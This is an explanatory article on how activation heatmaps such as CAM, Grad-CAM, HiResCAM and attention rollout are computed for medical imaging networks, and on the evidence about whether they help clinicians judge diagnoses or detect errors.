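# Do heatmaps of a neural network's hidden activations justify clinical trust?

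## What is an activation heatmap, and what is claimed for it in medicine?

An activation heatmap is a coloured overlay on an image, made from the numbers a neural network produces internally while processing that image. Red usually marks high values and blue low ones. In medical research, the image is typically an X-ray, a scan or a microscope photograph for which the network has given a diagnosis, and researchers print the heatmap beside it to show what the diagnosis was based on. Many also say that these heatmaps should give clinicians confidence in the system. Whether they should depends on what the colours measure and what exactly clinicians are meant to be confident of.

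### From an X-ray to a coloured map

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts its settings, called weights, on labelled examples until its outputs mostly match the labels. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one on chest X-rays in *PulmoX-Net*. It takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1, and outputs a score for each of nine labels, such as "normal", "obstructive lung diseases" and "chest wall changes". The label with the highest score is the prediction. It was right on 89% of 1,347 test images.

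The layers between the input pixels and the output scores are called hidden layers. Each consists of many units. A unit in an early layer takes a small patch of the image, such as three pixels by three, multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, adds up the results and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. If the weights are negative on the left of the patch and positive on the right, the activation is large where the image goes from dark to bright from left to right, as at the edge of a rib, and zero where the grey is even.

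The network slides the same weights across the whole image, and the resulting grid of activations is a feature map. A layer has many feature maps, also called channels, one for each set of weights. The next layer does the same kind of calculation on these grids instead of the pixels, so its units respond to combinations of edges, and later layers respond to larger shapes and textures. In ResNet-101, a widely used design, the first block of layers turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 feature maps, each 56 by 56.

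Training determines what a channel responds to, without anyone choosing it. A channel in a late layer may respond to fluid at the base of the lung, a pacemaker, a letter printed in the corner of the film, or some mixture that has no name. This is why people want to look inside the network.

To make a heatmap, a program combines the feature maps of one hidden layer into a grid, stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it. Some versions add the feature maps together without regard to any diagnosis. Most versions weight each feature map for a chosen class, so the same X-ray has different heatmaps for "normal" and "chest wall changes". The most common method, Grad-CAM, weights each feature map by how strongly changes in it affect the score for the chosen class, then keeps only the positive values of the weighted sum. These class-specific heatmaps are a type of saliency map, which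 scores parts of the input by their supposed importance to the output.

All of these are post hoc explanations, which means researchers compute them after training, for a model that was not designed to be interpretable. A doctor who adds up points on a printed risk score can see the reasoning in the score itself. A heatmap is an additional calculation meant to explain the model's output, and it can be misleading even when the model's own calculation is sound.

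### Plausible, faithful, and worth trusting

The key distinction in this debate is between plausible explanations, which match what a human expert would expect to see, and faithful ones, which reflect what the model actually used. Plausibility is usually measured by localisation, the overlap between the heatmap and a region that experts have marked.

A heatmap can easily look sensible to a radiologist even when the network's score barely depends on the disease. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine whose images have a slightly different grain all over. A network can learn to predict pneumonia from the grain. This is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease. The heatmap for "pneumonia" will probably still be bright somewhere, since the colour scale usually runs from the lowest value in the map to the highest.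 The red patch may well fall on a lung, because the lungs fill much of the frame and contain much of its contrast. A radiologist would find this sensible, even though painting out the pneumonia would hardly change the score.

A single patch on a coarse map can also cover two things. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. If many of the training images show patients who already have the tube, the network can score well by detecting tubes. The tube and the collapse lie in the same part of the chest, so a radiologist looking for the collapse will see it marked in red even if the network detected only the tube.

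A heatmap can also look absurd to a clinician and still be faithful to the network. If a map highlights a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, it may be correctly showing that the network relied on the marker, which would make it one of the most useful maps the developers could get. Clinicians cannot use their knowledge of anatomy to tell whether a map is faithful, because that depends on what the network used. In their review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) warn that a heatmap in the expected place can reassure a clinician and still be poor evidence that the network relied on that area.

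In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Alon Jacovi and colleagues define trusting a system as believing that it will do something specific, such as detect collapsed lungs at a stated rate, and accepting the risk that it won't. The trust is warranted if it is caused by the system's real ability to do this. One could test this in principle by making the system worse and checking whether trust falls. If a heatmap looks equally good on a good network and a bad one, any trust it adds is unwarranted.

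Al-Hammad and colleagues also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a clinician does with the output. A radiologist may speak well of a system but still overrule it daily, or may follow a system they distrust when there are many scans to read.

### Four claims in one picture

Researchers use heatmaps to support at least four claims: that the network relies on signs of the disease rather than some other cue, that a particular prediction is right, that developers can find the network's faults, and that clinicians will make better decisions. They tend to shift from one claim to the next within a paragraph.

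The first claim is the most common. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (October 2026) sorted photographs of blood cells into nine types and found that the heatmaps fell on nuclei, granules and cytoplasm, where a haematologist would look. They call this "a reassuring fact that builds trust in the system's reasoning process". Elsewhere in the article, they caution that the maps should not be read as proof of the model's underlying reasoning, and describe them as an indicator of plausibility. The caution is correct, but it removes most of the basis for the reassurance, which was about the system's reasoning.

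Wu and colleagues had clinicians review 100 heatmaps from their chest X-ray network. The bright area fully or partly matched the expected abnormality in 95% of the maps, and the mean plausibility score was 4.39 out of 5. All 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the review does not show whether maps from the roughly 145 wrong predictions in the test set would have looked worse. In 9% of the reviewed maps, the clinicians saw that the colour highlighted artefacts, so the network may have reached the right answer for the wrong reason in those cases.

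Testing the first claim requires hiding the bright region of the input and checking whether the score drops. *TrustNet* (Inamdar, Gudigar and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a network that detects ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery, on CT scans. The researchers removed the pixels that each of three heatmap methods ranked highest, step by step, and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. It fell fastest for Grad-CAM, though the margin was small: 18.2 on a measure where lower is better, against 18.5 and 19.0 for two related methods. These results rank the three methods against one another, but the paper doesn't report the comparison with random pixel removal that one would want for judging whether any of them is good.

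The second claim is bolder because it concerns the individual patient. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Network-Based Diagnostic Model for a Solid, Indeterminate Solitary Pulmonary Nodule*, trained a ResNet-101 to separate benign from malignant lung nodules on the CT scans of 459 patients. They report high activation on and beside the nodule "only when the nodule was correctly classified". If that held in general, a doctor could spot the network's mistakes from the map. But the figure they cite shows two nodules, each with one map for the class "benign" and one for "malignant", so it compares maps for different classes rather than maps from correctly and incorrectly classified cases. The network misclassified eight of the 47 test patients, and the article gives no tally of how their maps looked. The researchers had also cropped every scan to centre the nodule, so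 any map that is brightest at the centre would highlight it.

Inamdar and colleagues picked six images at random and describe the heatmaps for each of the four possible outcomes. The colour matched the visible damage when the network correctly found a stroke, and they conclude that the lesion drove the decision. The colour was diffuse or misplaced when the network missed a stroke, and lay over unimportant regions when it raised a false alarm. When the network correctly found no stroke, there was little colour, or the colour lay over regions of no diagnostic value.

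Six images leave one or two for each outcome, and the paper describes no attempt to hide the outcomes from whoever read the maps. A more serious problem is that colour over irrelevant tissue is taken as a sign of error in the false positives but as a sign of health in the true negatives, so a reader who did not already know the answer could not use this rule. Testing the second claim requires taking many correct and incorrect predictions and checking whether the maps can be used to tell them apart without the true labels. The maps should also do this better than the model's own confidence, which is already available for every prediction.

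Yeo, Tahayori and colleagues (2023) make the third claim, about faults, in *Evaluation of techniques to improve a deep learning algorithm*. Their network looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT, and they show heatmaps for correct predictions in one figure and incorrect predictions in another. They argue that the maps can help users notice when the model gives weight to insignificant features, which is a step towards a system that people can correct. A heatmap has to do less to support this claim than the second one, because a developer with labelled data already knows which predictions were wrong.

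Even so, the examples differ. In one missed bleed, the colour did not cover the abnormal area. In another, a subdural haemorrhage (blood between two of the membranes around the brain), the colour covered the suspicious area, but the score was still below the threshold. A developer might infer from the first map that the network did not detect the abnormal area at all, and from the second that the threshold or the training data needs adjusting. Those are reasonable guesses, but Yeo and colleagues do not report acting on either and checking the result. Their maps also come from one component of the final system because, they write, Grad-CAM does not apply to a combination of several models. Direct evidence for the third claim would come from planting a known fault in a network and testing whether developers find it more often with the maps than without.

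The fourth claim is about people, so the evidence for it must come from people. Mehmood and colleagues asked three haematopathologists to rate 150 heatmaps, 50 each. In about 87% of cases, the rater reported that the heatmap had increased their trust in the prediction. But the raters answered after learning the true label, and the network was right in 135 of the 150 cases, so some of the added trust may have come from seeing a correct answer rather than from the heatmap.

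The 15 wrong predictions matter more. The paper reports that the raters lowered their trust in nine of these and kept or raised it in six. But its overall tally has only two cases of lowered trust in the full set of 150, so the two figures cannot both be right. On either figure, the map did not lower the raters' trust in a good share of the errors, even though the true label was on the screen.

Opinions are only indirect evidence about decisions. Sun and colleagues did measure decisions. Three radiologists, reading in consensus, correctly classified 66% of the test nodules without the network and 85% with it. That is a large gain, though on 47 patients, and because the study compared having the network with not having it, it doesn't show whether heatmaps helped. To isolate the heatmap's effect, a study has to give one group of clinicians the prediction alone and another group the prediction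 with the heatmap.

Success on one of these claims does not guarantee success on the next. In the subdural haemorrhage case, the map was in the right place but the prediction was wrong. By Mehmood and colleagues' count, this happened in 1.8% of their 3,205 test images, while both the map and the prediction were wrong in 0.6%. So about three in four errors came with a map in the right place. In another 0.9% of images, the map was off target but the prediction was right. These figures need some caution, because the two off-target groups total about 48 images but the paper elsewhere gives 110. Still, every combination occurs. A network may use signs of the disease and still misjudge it, and a map that helps an engineer debug the network may not help a clinician who has one patient and no label.

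### How often anyone tests the maps

Three reviews published in 2026 counted how researchers evaluate their explanations. The reviews differ too much in scope and definitions for their numbers to be pooled, but their results support the same conclusion.

Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, examined 32 studies of volumetric images such as CT and MRI. Of these, 21 used Grad-CAM or a related method. Four of the 32 reported a quantitative test of the explanation itself, rather than of the network's accuracy. Two of these tested faithfulness by altering the highlighted regions and checking whether the prediction changed. One measured localisation, and one checked whether the values in the map added up to the class score. The other 28 either relied on visual inspection or comparison with anatomy or expert opinion, or reported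 no separate evaluation of the explanation.

*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count, covering 371 studies from 2017 to 2024, and includes explanations other than heatmaps, such as rankings of measured tumour features. It classes 193 of the studies as having validated the explanation in some way. Experts or users judged the explanation in 104 of these, 10 used quantitative metrics, and 74 used a mixture of methods that may or may not have included metrics. (The categories add up to 196, so a few studies may appear twice.) Even if every mixture included a metric, 84 of the 371 studies, fewer than a quarter, measured the quality of the explanation.

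Al-Hammad and colleagues found 61 studies of dental and jaw imaging, none of which had tested faithfulness as the reviewers defined it. That definition left out eight studies with other quantitative analyses of the explanations. In 56 of the 61 studies, researchers had checked plausibility, meaning whether the explanation fell on a sensible piece of anatomy. Most did this by eye, and six used a formal measure of localisation. The most common form of evaluation was qualitative assessment, used in 27 studies. Sixteen studies had clinicians read cases or model outputs in a structured way, and one measured whether clinicians trusted the explanations.

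## How are the maps computed, and what do the colours stand for?

The formula behind a heatmap determines what its red patches can mean. Heatmaps made with different formulas look much alike, so a reader has to know which one the researchers used.

Most of the methods apply to convolutional networks, which slide small sets of weights across an image. These methods start from the K feature maps of one hidden layer, each a grid of H rows and W columns. In the formulas below, Aₖ(u, v) is the activation of channel k in row u and column v, and z is the network's score for the chosen class before a last step turns it into a probability.

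### Raw feature maps

The simplest heatmap averages the channels:

R(u, v) = (1/K) Σₖ Aₖ(u, v)

Some researchers display a single channel instead. MathWorks' *Deep Learning Visualization Methods*, a guide to a commercial toolbox, has an example in which a dog's eyes and nose are white and everything else is black.

A bright cell in such a map means that the units there produced large values. The formula doesn't use the diagnosis, so an X-ray gets the same map whether the map is meant to explain "pneumonia" or "normal". A channel that lowers the pneumonia score adds as much brightness as one that raises it.

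### Class activation maps

Class activation mapping, or CAM, brings in the diagnosis by using the network's own weights. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced it for networks that end in two simple steps. In the first step, called global average pooling, the network replaces each feature map with its average over all positions. Then a linear layer multiplies each average by a weight wₖ for the class, adds up the results and adds a constant b, the bias:

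z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (average of Aₖ)

CAM applies the same weights to the feature maps before averaging:

M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u, v)

A positive cell raised the score for the class, and a negative cell lowered it. The average of Aₖ is its sum over all positions divided by HW, the number of cells. Multiplying the score equation by HW and changing the order of the sums therefore gives

Σᵤᵥ M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ Σᵤᵥ Aₖ(u, v) = HW(z − b)

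The values in the map always add up to the class score, apart from the bias and a fixed factor. Zhou and colleagues derived this for a version that uses sums instead of averages and has no bias. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) give the general form in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* and call the map a "spatial rearrangement" of the evidence in the score.

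The score fixes the total evidence in the map, so the map is not an independent check on the score. If a network wrongly gives a high score for pneumonia, the map must still contain a lot of positive evidence somewhere. A doctor who takes the strength of that evidence as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice. The score does not fix where the evidence lies, so its location could still help to expose errors, though Chapagai and colleagues found that it added almost nothing beyond the model's confidence.

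A two-by-two grid is enough to check the arithmetic. Suppose the last layer has two channels:

- Channel 1 has an activation of 4 in the upper left cell and 0 elsewhere. Its weight for the class is 1.
- Channel 2 has an activation of 2 in the lower right cell and 0 elsewhere. Its weight is −1.

The bias is 0. The two averages are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The class map has 4 in the upper left, −2 in the lower right and 0 in the other two cells. It sums to 2, which is HW(z − b) = 4 × 0.5.

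The raw activation map for the same image has 2 in the upper left and 1 in the lower right, so it highlights the lower right corner even though the activation there counts against the class. If the class is "fluid around the lung", channel 2 might be responding to the sharp lower corner of a healthy lung, which fluid would blunt. A radiologist looking at the raw map could easily mistake the highlighted corner for a sign of fluid.

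### Grad-CAM

CAM needs a network with the right ending. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by replacing the weights with gradients. The gradient ∂z/∂Aₖ(u, v) is the rate at which the class score changes as one activation increases slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all positions to get a single weight per channel, then keeps only the positive values of the weighted sum:

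αₖ = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u, v)

G(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

In a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient for channel k is wₖ/HW in every cell, so Grad-CAM is the class activation map divided by HW, with negative values set to zero. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight chest X-rays. Grad-CAM multiplied by HW matched the class activation map to within 0.00002, where the highest value was 31.25.

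In the two-channel example, the Grad-CAM weights are 0.25 and −0.25. The weighted sum is 1 in the upper left and −0.5 in the lower right. The last step changes the −0.5 to 0, so the map doesn't show the evidence against the class.

Channel 2's negative contribution would disappear from the heatmap however large it was. If the channel's activation rises from 2 to 8, the score falls from 0.5 to −1. The sigmoid function converts these scores to probabilities of 62% and 27%, so with a 50% threshold the prediction would change from positive to negative while the Grad-CAM heatmap stayed the same.

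Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they wanted to find objects in photographs, where negative cells probably belong to other objects. This worked for that purpose, since their error rate for locating objects rose from about 60% to 75% when they kept the negative values. But a diagnosis often depends on weighing signs for and against a disease, and a map that leaves out the signs against it cannot show how the score came about. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients, which in the example would highlight only the lower right corner. Printing both maps would show clinicians more of the evidence behind the score.

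Many other methods keep the weighted sum but calculate the weights differently. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) describes two that need no gradients. Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask over the input image, runs the masked image through the network and takes the resulting class score as the weight. Ablation-CAM sets a feature map to zero, or to its average, and takes the size of the change in the class score as the weight.

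### HiResCAM

Grad-CAM's averaging step causes a different problem. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that with one weight per channel, a feature map can only keep its pattern or have the whole pattern reversed. If the network uses the same channel as evidence for the class in one place and against it in another, Grad-CAM cannot represent this. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

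X(u, v) = Σₖ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u, v) × Aₖ(u, v)

Suppose a network has one channel, with activations of 2 in both upper cells and 0 in both lower cells. The gradients are 3 and −1 in the upper cells and 0 in the lower ones. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by the average gradient, 0.5, so both upper cells get a value of 1. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own cell's gradient, so they get 6 and −2.

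If the network's last step is a single linear layer applied directly to this grid with zero bias, the gradients are the layer's weights and the score is 6 − 2 = 4. Setting the upper right activation to zero would raise the score to 6, yet Grad-CAM colours that cell as strongly as the one that supports the class.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network on everyday photographs, permanently disconnecting the bottom 9 of the final grid's 14 rows from the score. The gradients in those rows are zero, so HiResCAM is zero there too. Grad-CAM applies each channel's average weight to the whole grid, so it still coloured parts of the image that could not affect the score. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM have the same weakness because they also use one weight for each whole feature map.

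Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM highlights only locations that raise the class score, provided that the network ends in one linear layer and the map comes from the last convolutional layer. This holds because HiResCAM then reproduces the arithmetic of the score, so its values add up to z − b, as the 6 and −2 did above. That makes it faithful at this layer, but no more independent of the score than CAM is.

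The HiResCAM paper does not claim the guarantee for networks that end in several linear layers. If a network ends in average pooling followed by one linear layer, the gradients within each channel are all equal, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map once negative values are removed and the map is rescaled. Standard ResNets and DenseNets, which are common in medical research, end this way, so switching to HiResCAM would not change their maps.

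Where the methods differ, Grad-CAM's maps often look better. Draelos and Carin had crowd workers compare the two methods on 250 image-class pairs. For most object types, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's coloured areas to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of answers rated Grad-CAM's area as larger and 14% rated HiResCAM's as larger. The averaging error can make a map look more plausible, because a map that spreads beyond the cells the network relied on can cover more of the object.

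Grad-CAM can also suggest a fault that the network does not have. In two chest CT examples from Draelos and Carin, it coloured the heart and the body wall for abnormalities of the lung, while HiResCAM coloured the lungs. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network because of them.

### Eigen-CAM

Eigen-CAM ignores the class altogether. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, compute it from the activations alone. One can arrange these in a table O, with a row for each position in the grid and a column for each channel. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the mixture of channels v₁ that captures as much of the table's total squared activation as possible. The map is the strength of that mixture at each position:

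E = O v₁

In the two-channel example, channel 1 has the larger activation and does not overlap with channel 2, so v₁ consists of channel 1 alone. Eigen-CAM gives the upper left cell a value of 4 and the rest 0, which happens to match Grad-CAM. Now suppose the network also scores a second class, with the weights reversed to −1 for channel 1 and 1 for channel 2. The table below gives the values in the upper left and lower right cells for both classes.

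| Method | First class (score 0.5) | Second class (score −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| CAM | 4 and −2 | −4 and 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| HiResCAM | 1 and −0.5 | −1 and 0.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 |

For the second class, Eigen-CAM highlights only the cell that counts against it.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present this independence from the class as a strength. For one photograph, a network assigned a probability of 0.54 to "dogsled" and only 0.13 to "collie", yet the Eigen-CAM map highlighted the collie. They also altered two images slightly so that the network's prediction changed. The Grad-CAM maps changed too, but the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical.

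A heatmap that stays the same when the diagnosis changes can be useful for finding the main object in a photograph. It is seriously flawed as an explanation of a diagnosis, because it cannot show why the network chose one diagnosis over another, and a clinician would find it equally convincing beside either.

### Attention maps in transformers

Many recent medical models are vision transformers, which divide the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Chapagai and colleagues trained a version with 400 patch tokens and one class token, from which the last layer computes the diagnosis. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. The weights, called attention, are never negative, and each token's weights add up to 1.

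The simplest attention map shows the weights that the class token gives to the patches in the last layer. But by that layer, each patch token also contains information from many other patches. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) found that attention in the upper layers of a language model was close to uniform and gave little indication of which words mattered.

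Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the mixing back to the input. Let P(l) be the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over the parallel sets of weights that each layer has. A transformer also adds each token's old content to the new mixture, so rollout gives half the weight to the token itself, using the identity matrix I, and multiplies the layers together:

B(l) = 0.5 P(l) + 0.5 I

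Rollout = B(L) × … × B(2) × B(1)

Here L is the number of layers. Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, patch 1 attends only to patch 2, while the class token and patch 2 attend only to themselves. In the second, the class token attends only to patch 1. The last layer's attention map gives patch 1 a value of 1 and patch 2 a value of 0. Rollout gives each patch 0.25, because half of what patch 1 passes to the class token came from patch 2.

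Rollout still leaves out what the tokens contain and whether that content raises or lowers a score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that the map is the same whichever class has the highest score. A clinician who sees a rollout map beside "malignant" would therefore see the same map if the model had predicted "benign" for that image.

Some variants make attention maps specific to a class by combining attention with gradients. Researchers also apply Grad-CAM to transformers, treating the patch tokens as cells in a grid. Neither the sum identity nor HiResCAM's guarantee holds for a transformer that uses a class token. Indeed, Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM in the breast MRI tests in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026). Mixing also remains a problem, since a token in a late layer may hold information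 from other positions. *SAP-ViT* (2026) proposes a medical transformer that classifies directly from the patch tokens, but it still needs an extra step to trace their contents back to the input patches.

### From a grid of numbers to a picture

To colour the grid of numbers, the program usually scales each map to its own range or maximum, so the strongest cell in every map turns red, however weak it is. In a network with average pooling, the class score depends on the sum of the map's cells, which this scaling discards. For example, if one class map is zero except for a cell of 4, and another is zero except for the same cell at 0.4, their pictures are identical, although the first score is ten times the second when the bias is 0.

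Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, ran into this problem when they compared heatmaps of damaged barley grains. They used one scale for the whole set of images, based on the 99th percentile of all values so that a few extreme ones would not wash out the rest. Medical researchers could do the same. A shared scale would be especially helpful when they print correct and incorrect predictions side by side, because readers compare the colours.

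Scaling can also fail for very confident predictions. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports that Grad-CAM maps go nearly dark when the network's output is close to 1. The gradients are then almost zero, and the small constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero exceeds the map's own range. Using the score before it is converted to a probability avoids this kind of saturation. Selvaraju and colleagues specify that score, and Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues use it for brain MRI in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026).

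Next, the program enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Chapagai and colleagues enlarged a 10-by-10 grid to 320 by 320 pixels. The program interpolates the values between cell centres, which produces smooth contours that can seem to trace anatomy. But each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or roughly 4 centimetres across on a standard chest film of about 35 by 43 centimetres. That is wider than a lung nodule, which radiologists define as a spot measuring 3 centimetres or less. A map this coarse can indicate a region of the lung, but its outline doesn't show the edge of a nodule.

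Even the region is less certain than it looks, because each cell depends on an area of the image, called its receptive field, that is much larger than the square beneath it. In the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the disconnected rows made up 64% of the final grid, but only 24% of the image had no effect on the score. The rest of the image under those rows still influenced the score through neighbouring cells. So a red patch over the edge of a lung may reflect something outside the patch, such as a wire or a printed marker. HiResCAM's guarantee does not rule this out, because it applies only to the cells of the last layer and not to the pixels beneath them.

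Researchers also choose which layer to use. Earlier layers usually have finer grids, but their units respond to simple edges and textures, and the sum identity holds only for the layer that feeds the average pooling. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, partly because it often gave the best-looking maps. *CAManim* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) states that researchers often pick the layer arbitrarily. If they try several layers and print the map whose colours best match the location of the disease, the map looks plausible partly because they selected it, so its plausibility is weaker evidence about the network.

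## Can a heatmap tell a right prediction from a wrong one?

The best medical evidence so far, from two networks at three sites, suggests that heatmaps barely help identify wrong predictions once you know the model's own confidence. Many published figures give the opposite impression, mostly because of how researchers choose and present their examples.

### What a gallery of cases leaves out

The usual evidence is a side-by-side display of heatmaps from correct and incorrect predictions. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (Dahes, 2025) shows Grad-CAM maps for mammograms that the network classified correctly with high confidence, and for critical mistakes such as cancers misclassified as benign or normal. Because the correct cases all had high confidence, any difference between the two groups of maps might reflect confidence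 rather than correctness.

Readers of a gallery of heatmaps also know whether each prediction was right before they judge its map. Knowing this made it possible to treat misplaced colour on the stroke scans in *TrustNet* as a sign of error in one case and as harmless in another.

A gallery also gives no rates. Suppose a network makes 1,000 positive calls, of which 360 are right. The map falls on target in 70% of the right calls and 60% of the wrong ones. These numbers are invented, but they give the following counts:

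| | Right calls | Wrong calls | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map on target | 252 | 384 | 40% |
| Map off target | 108 | 256 | 30% |

An on-target heatmap raises the chance that the prediction is right from 36% to about 40%, so a doctor who sees one should still expect the prediction to be wrong. But researchers making a figure could choose from 252 right predictions with on-target heatmaps and 256 wrong predictions with off-target ones. They could show only these without being dishonest, since most people would pick clear examples to illustrate a point. If they instead drew four right and four wrong predictions at random, all eight would match this pattern less than 1% of the time.

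Failure detection means ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, without knowing the true labels. Researchers often measure it by the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every right prediction above every wrong one gives 1. In the invented example, the right prediction has the better map in 28% of pairs and the two tie in 54%, so the AUROC is 0.28 + 0.54/2 = 0.55.

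Even a higher AUROC would not be enough, because a doctor learns nothing new from maps that look good mainly when the model's confidence is high. A detector that uses both the maps and the model's confidence has to beat one that uses confidence alone.

### Two networks, three sites and 303,768 decisions

Chapagai and colleagues published such a test in November 2026. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center. They then ran both on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as one site. Each network checked every X-ray for up to 12 findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, and made 303,768 decisions in total.

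Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive decisions, or flags, were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so a good error detector would have had many mistakes to catch. The networks also made different mistakes at different sites. DenseNet-121 flagged 42% of the X-rays that showed oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford, because thresholds chosen at the NIH did not suit Stanford. A warning about individual cases would be especially valuable after a network moves to a new hospital.

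Their main measure of confidence was the distance from the decision threshold, in log-odds. For a class with probability p and threshold t, the margin is

m = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

A positive margin produces a flag, and the margin's absolute value is the confidence. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a probability of 0.35 gives a margin of 0.23 and a probability of 0.6 gives 1.25. The detector also used how closely the network's output for an X-ray agreed with its output for the mirror image.

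To turn each heatmap into a number, the researchers calculated its anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the map's total value inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's value, E is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image gives an E of 1. Hospitals frame X-rays differently, and dividing by the region's share of the image keeps a tightly framed chest from scoring higher just because of its framing. A program found the region by outlining the lungs and heart and extending the outline slightly. On average, the region contained between 96% and 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal.

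The researchers set three hypotheses in advance. They expected maps for the same finding to be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, and maps for wrong flags to be less concentrated than maps for right ones. They also expected that adding enrichment to confidence would improve failure detection at new hospitals.

The first hypothesis held for DenseNet-121 within individual findings. Its maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps shifted in both directions. A hospital might use such shifts to notice that its patients or scanners differ from those in the training data, but a shift across thousands of maps does not show which predictions are wrong.

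The table gives the results for the other two hypotheses on flagged findings. The first two numeric columns are AUROCs for failure detection. The last column is the change in AUROC from adding enrichment to a detector that already uses the margin and the mirror-image agreement.

| Network and site | Confidence margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
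| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment alone was close to guessing in five of the six rows. In the other row, DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, it was informative but less so than confidence, and adding it made the detector worse.

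The largest gain for any group of decisions, including unflagged ones, was 0.008, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011. At most, the maps would help order 11 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000 pairs of one right and one wrong decision. These figures apply to a detector that the researchers calibrated at the NIH and then moved without adjustment, as a vendor might.

The result makes sense because the network flags a disease when it finds strong evidence for it, and that evidence usually lies in the chest whether or not the disease is there. For flagged findings, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with the margin, so the location of the evidence added information that the margin didn't provide, but it had little to do with whether the flag was right.

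### Why the maps made one detector worse

At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more chest-centred maps were slightly more likely to be wrong. The detector therefore learned a negative weight for enrichment (−0.071). In Hanoi, flags with more chest-centred maps were more likely to be correct, so this weight shifted the detector's scores in the wrong direction, and its AUROC fell from 0.669 to 0.646.

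The reversal also appeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with two other methods on up to 500 X-rays per site, so Grad-CAM did not cause it. LIME hides random patches of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the score. SHAP, in the version they used, estimates each pixel's contribution by comparing the image with a set of reference X-rays. For DenseNet-121, the AUROC of enrichment rose from 0.496 at the NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP. At Stanford, the AUROC with LIME was 0.411, so flags with chest-centred maps were more likely to be wrong there.

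Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings at each hospital, and their data show how this could happen. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, 195 times, but only 58 X-rays had that label, so at least 137 flags were wrong. Maps for infiltration had a median enrichment of 1.33, compared with 1.94 for an enlarged heart. Enrichment can therefore look informative simply because it differs between infiltration and heart flags, which a doctor can already tell apart by name.

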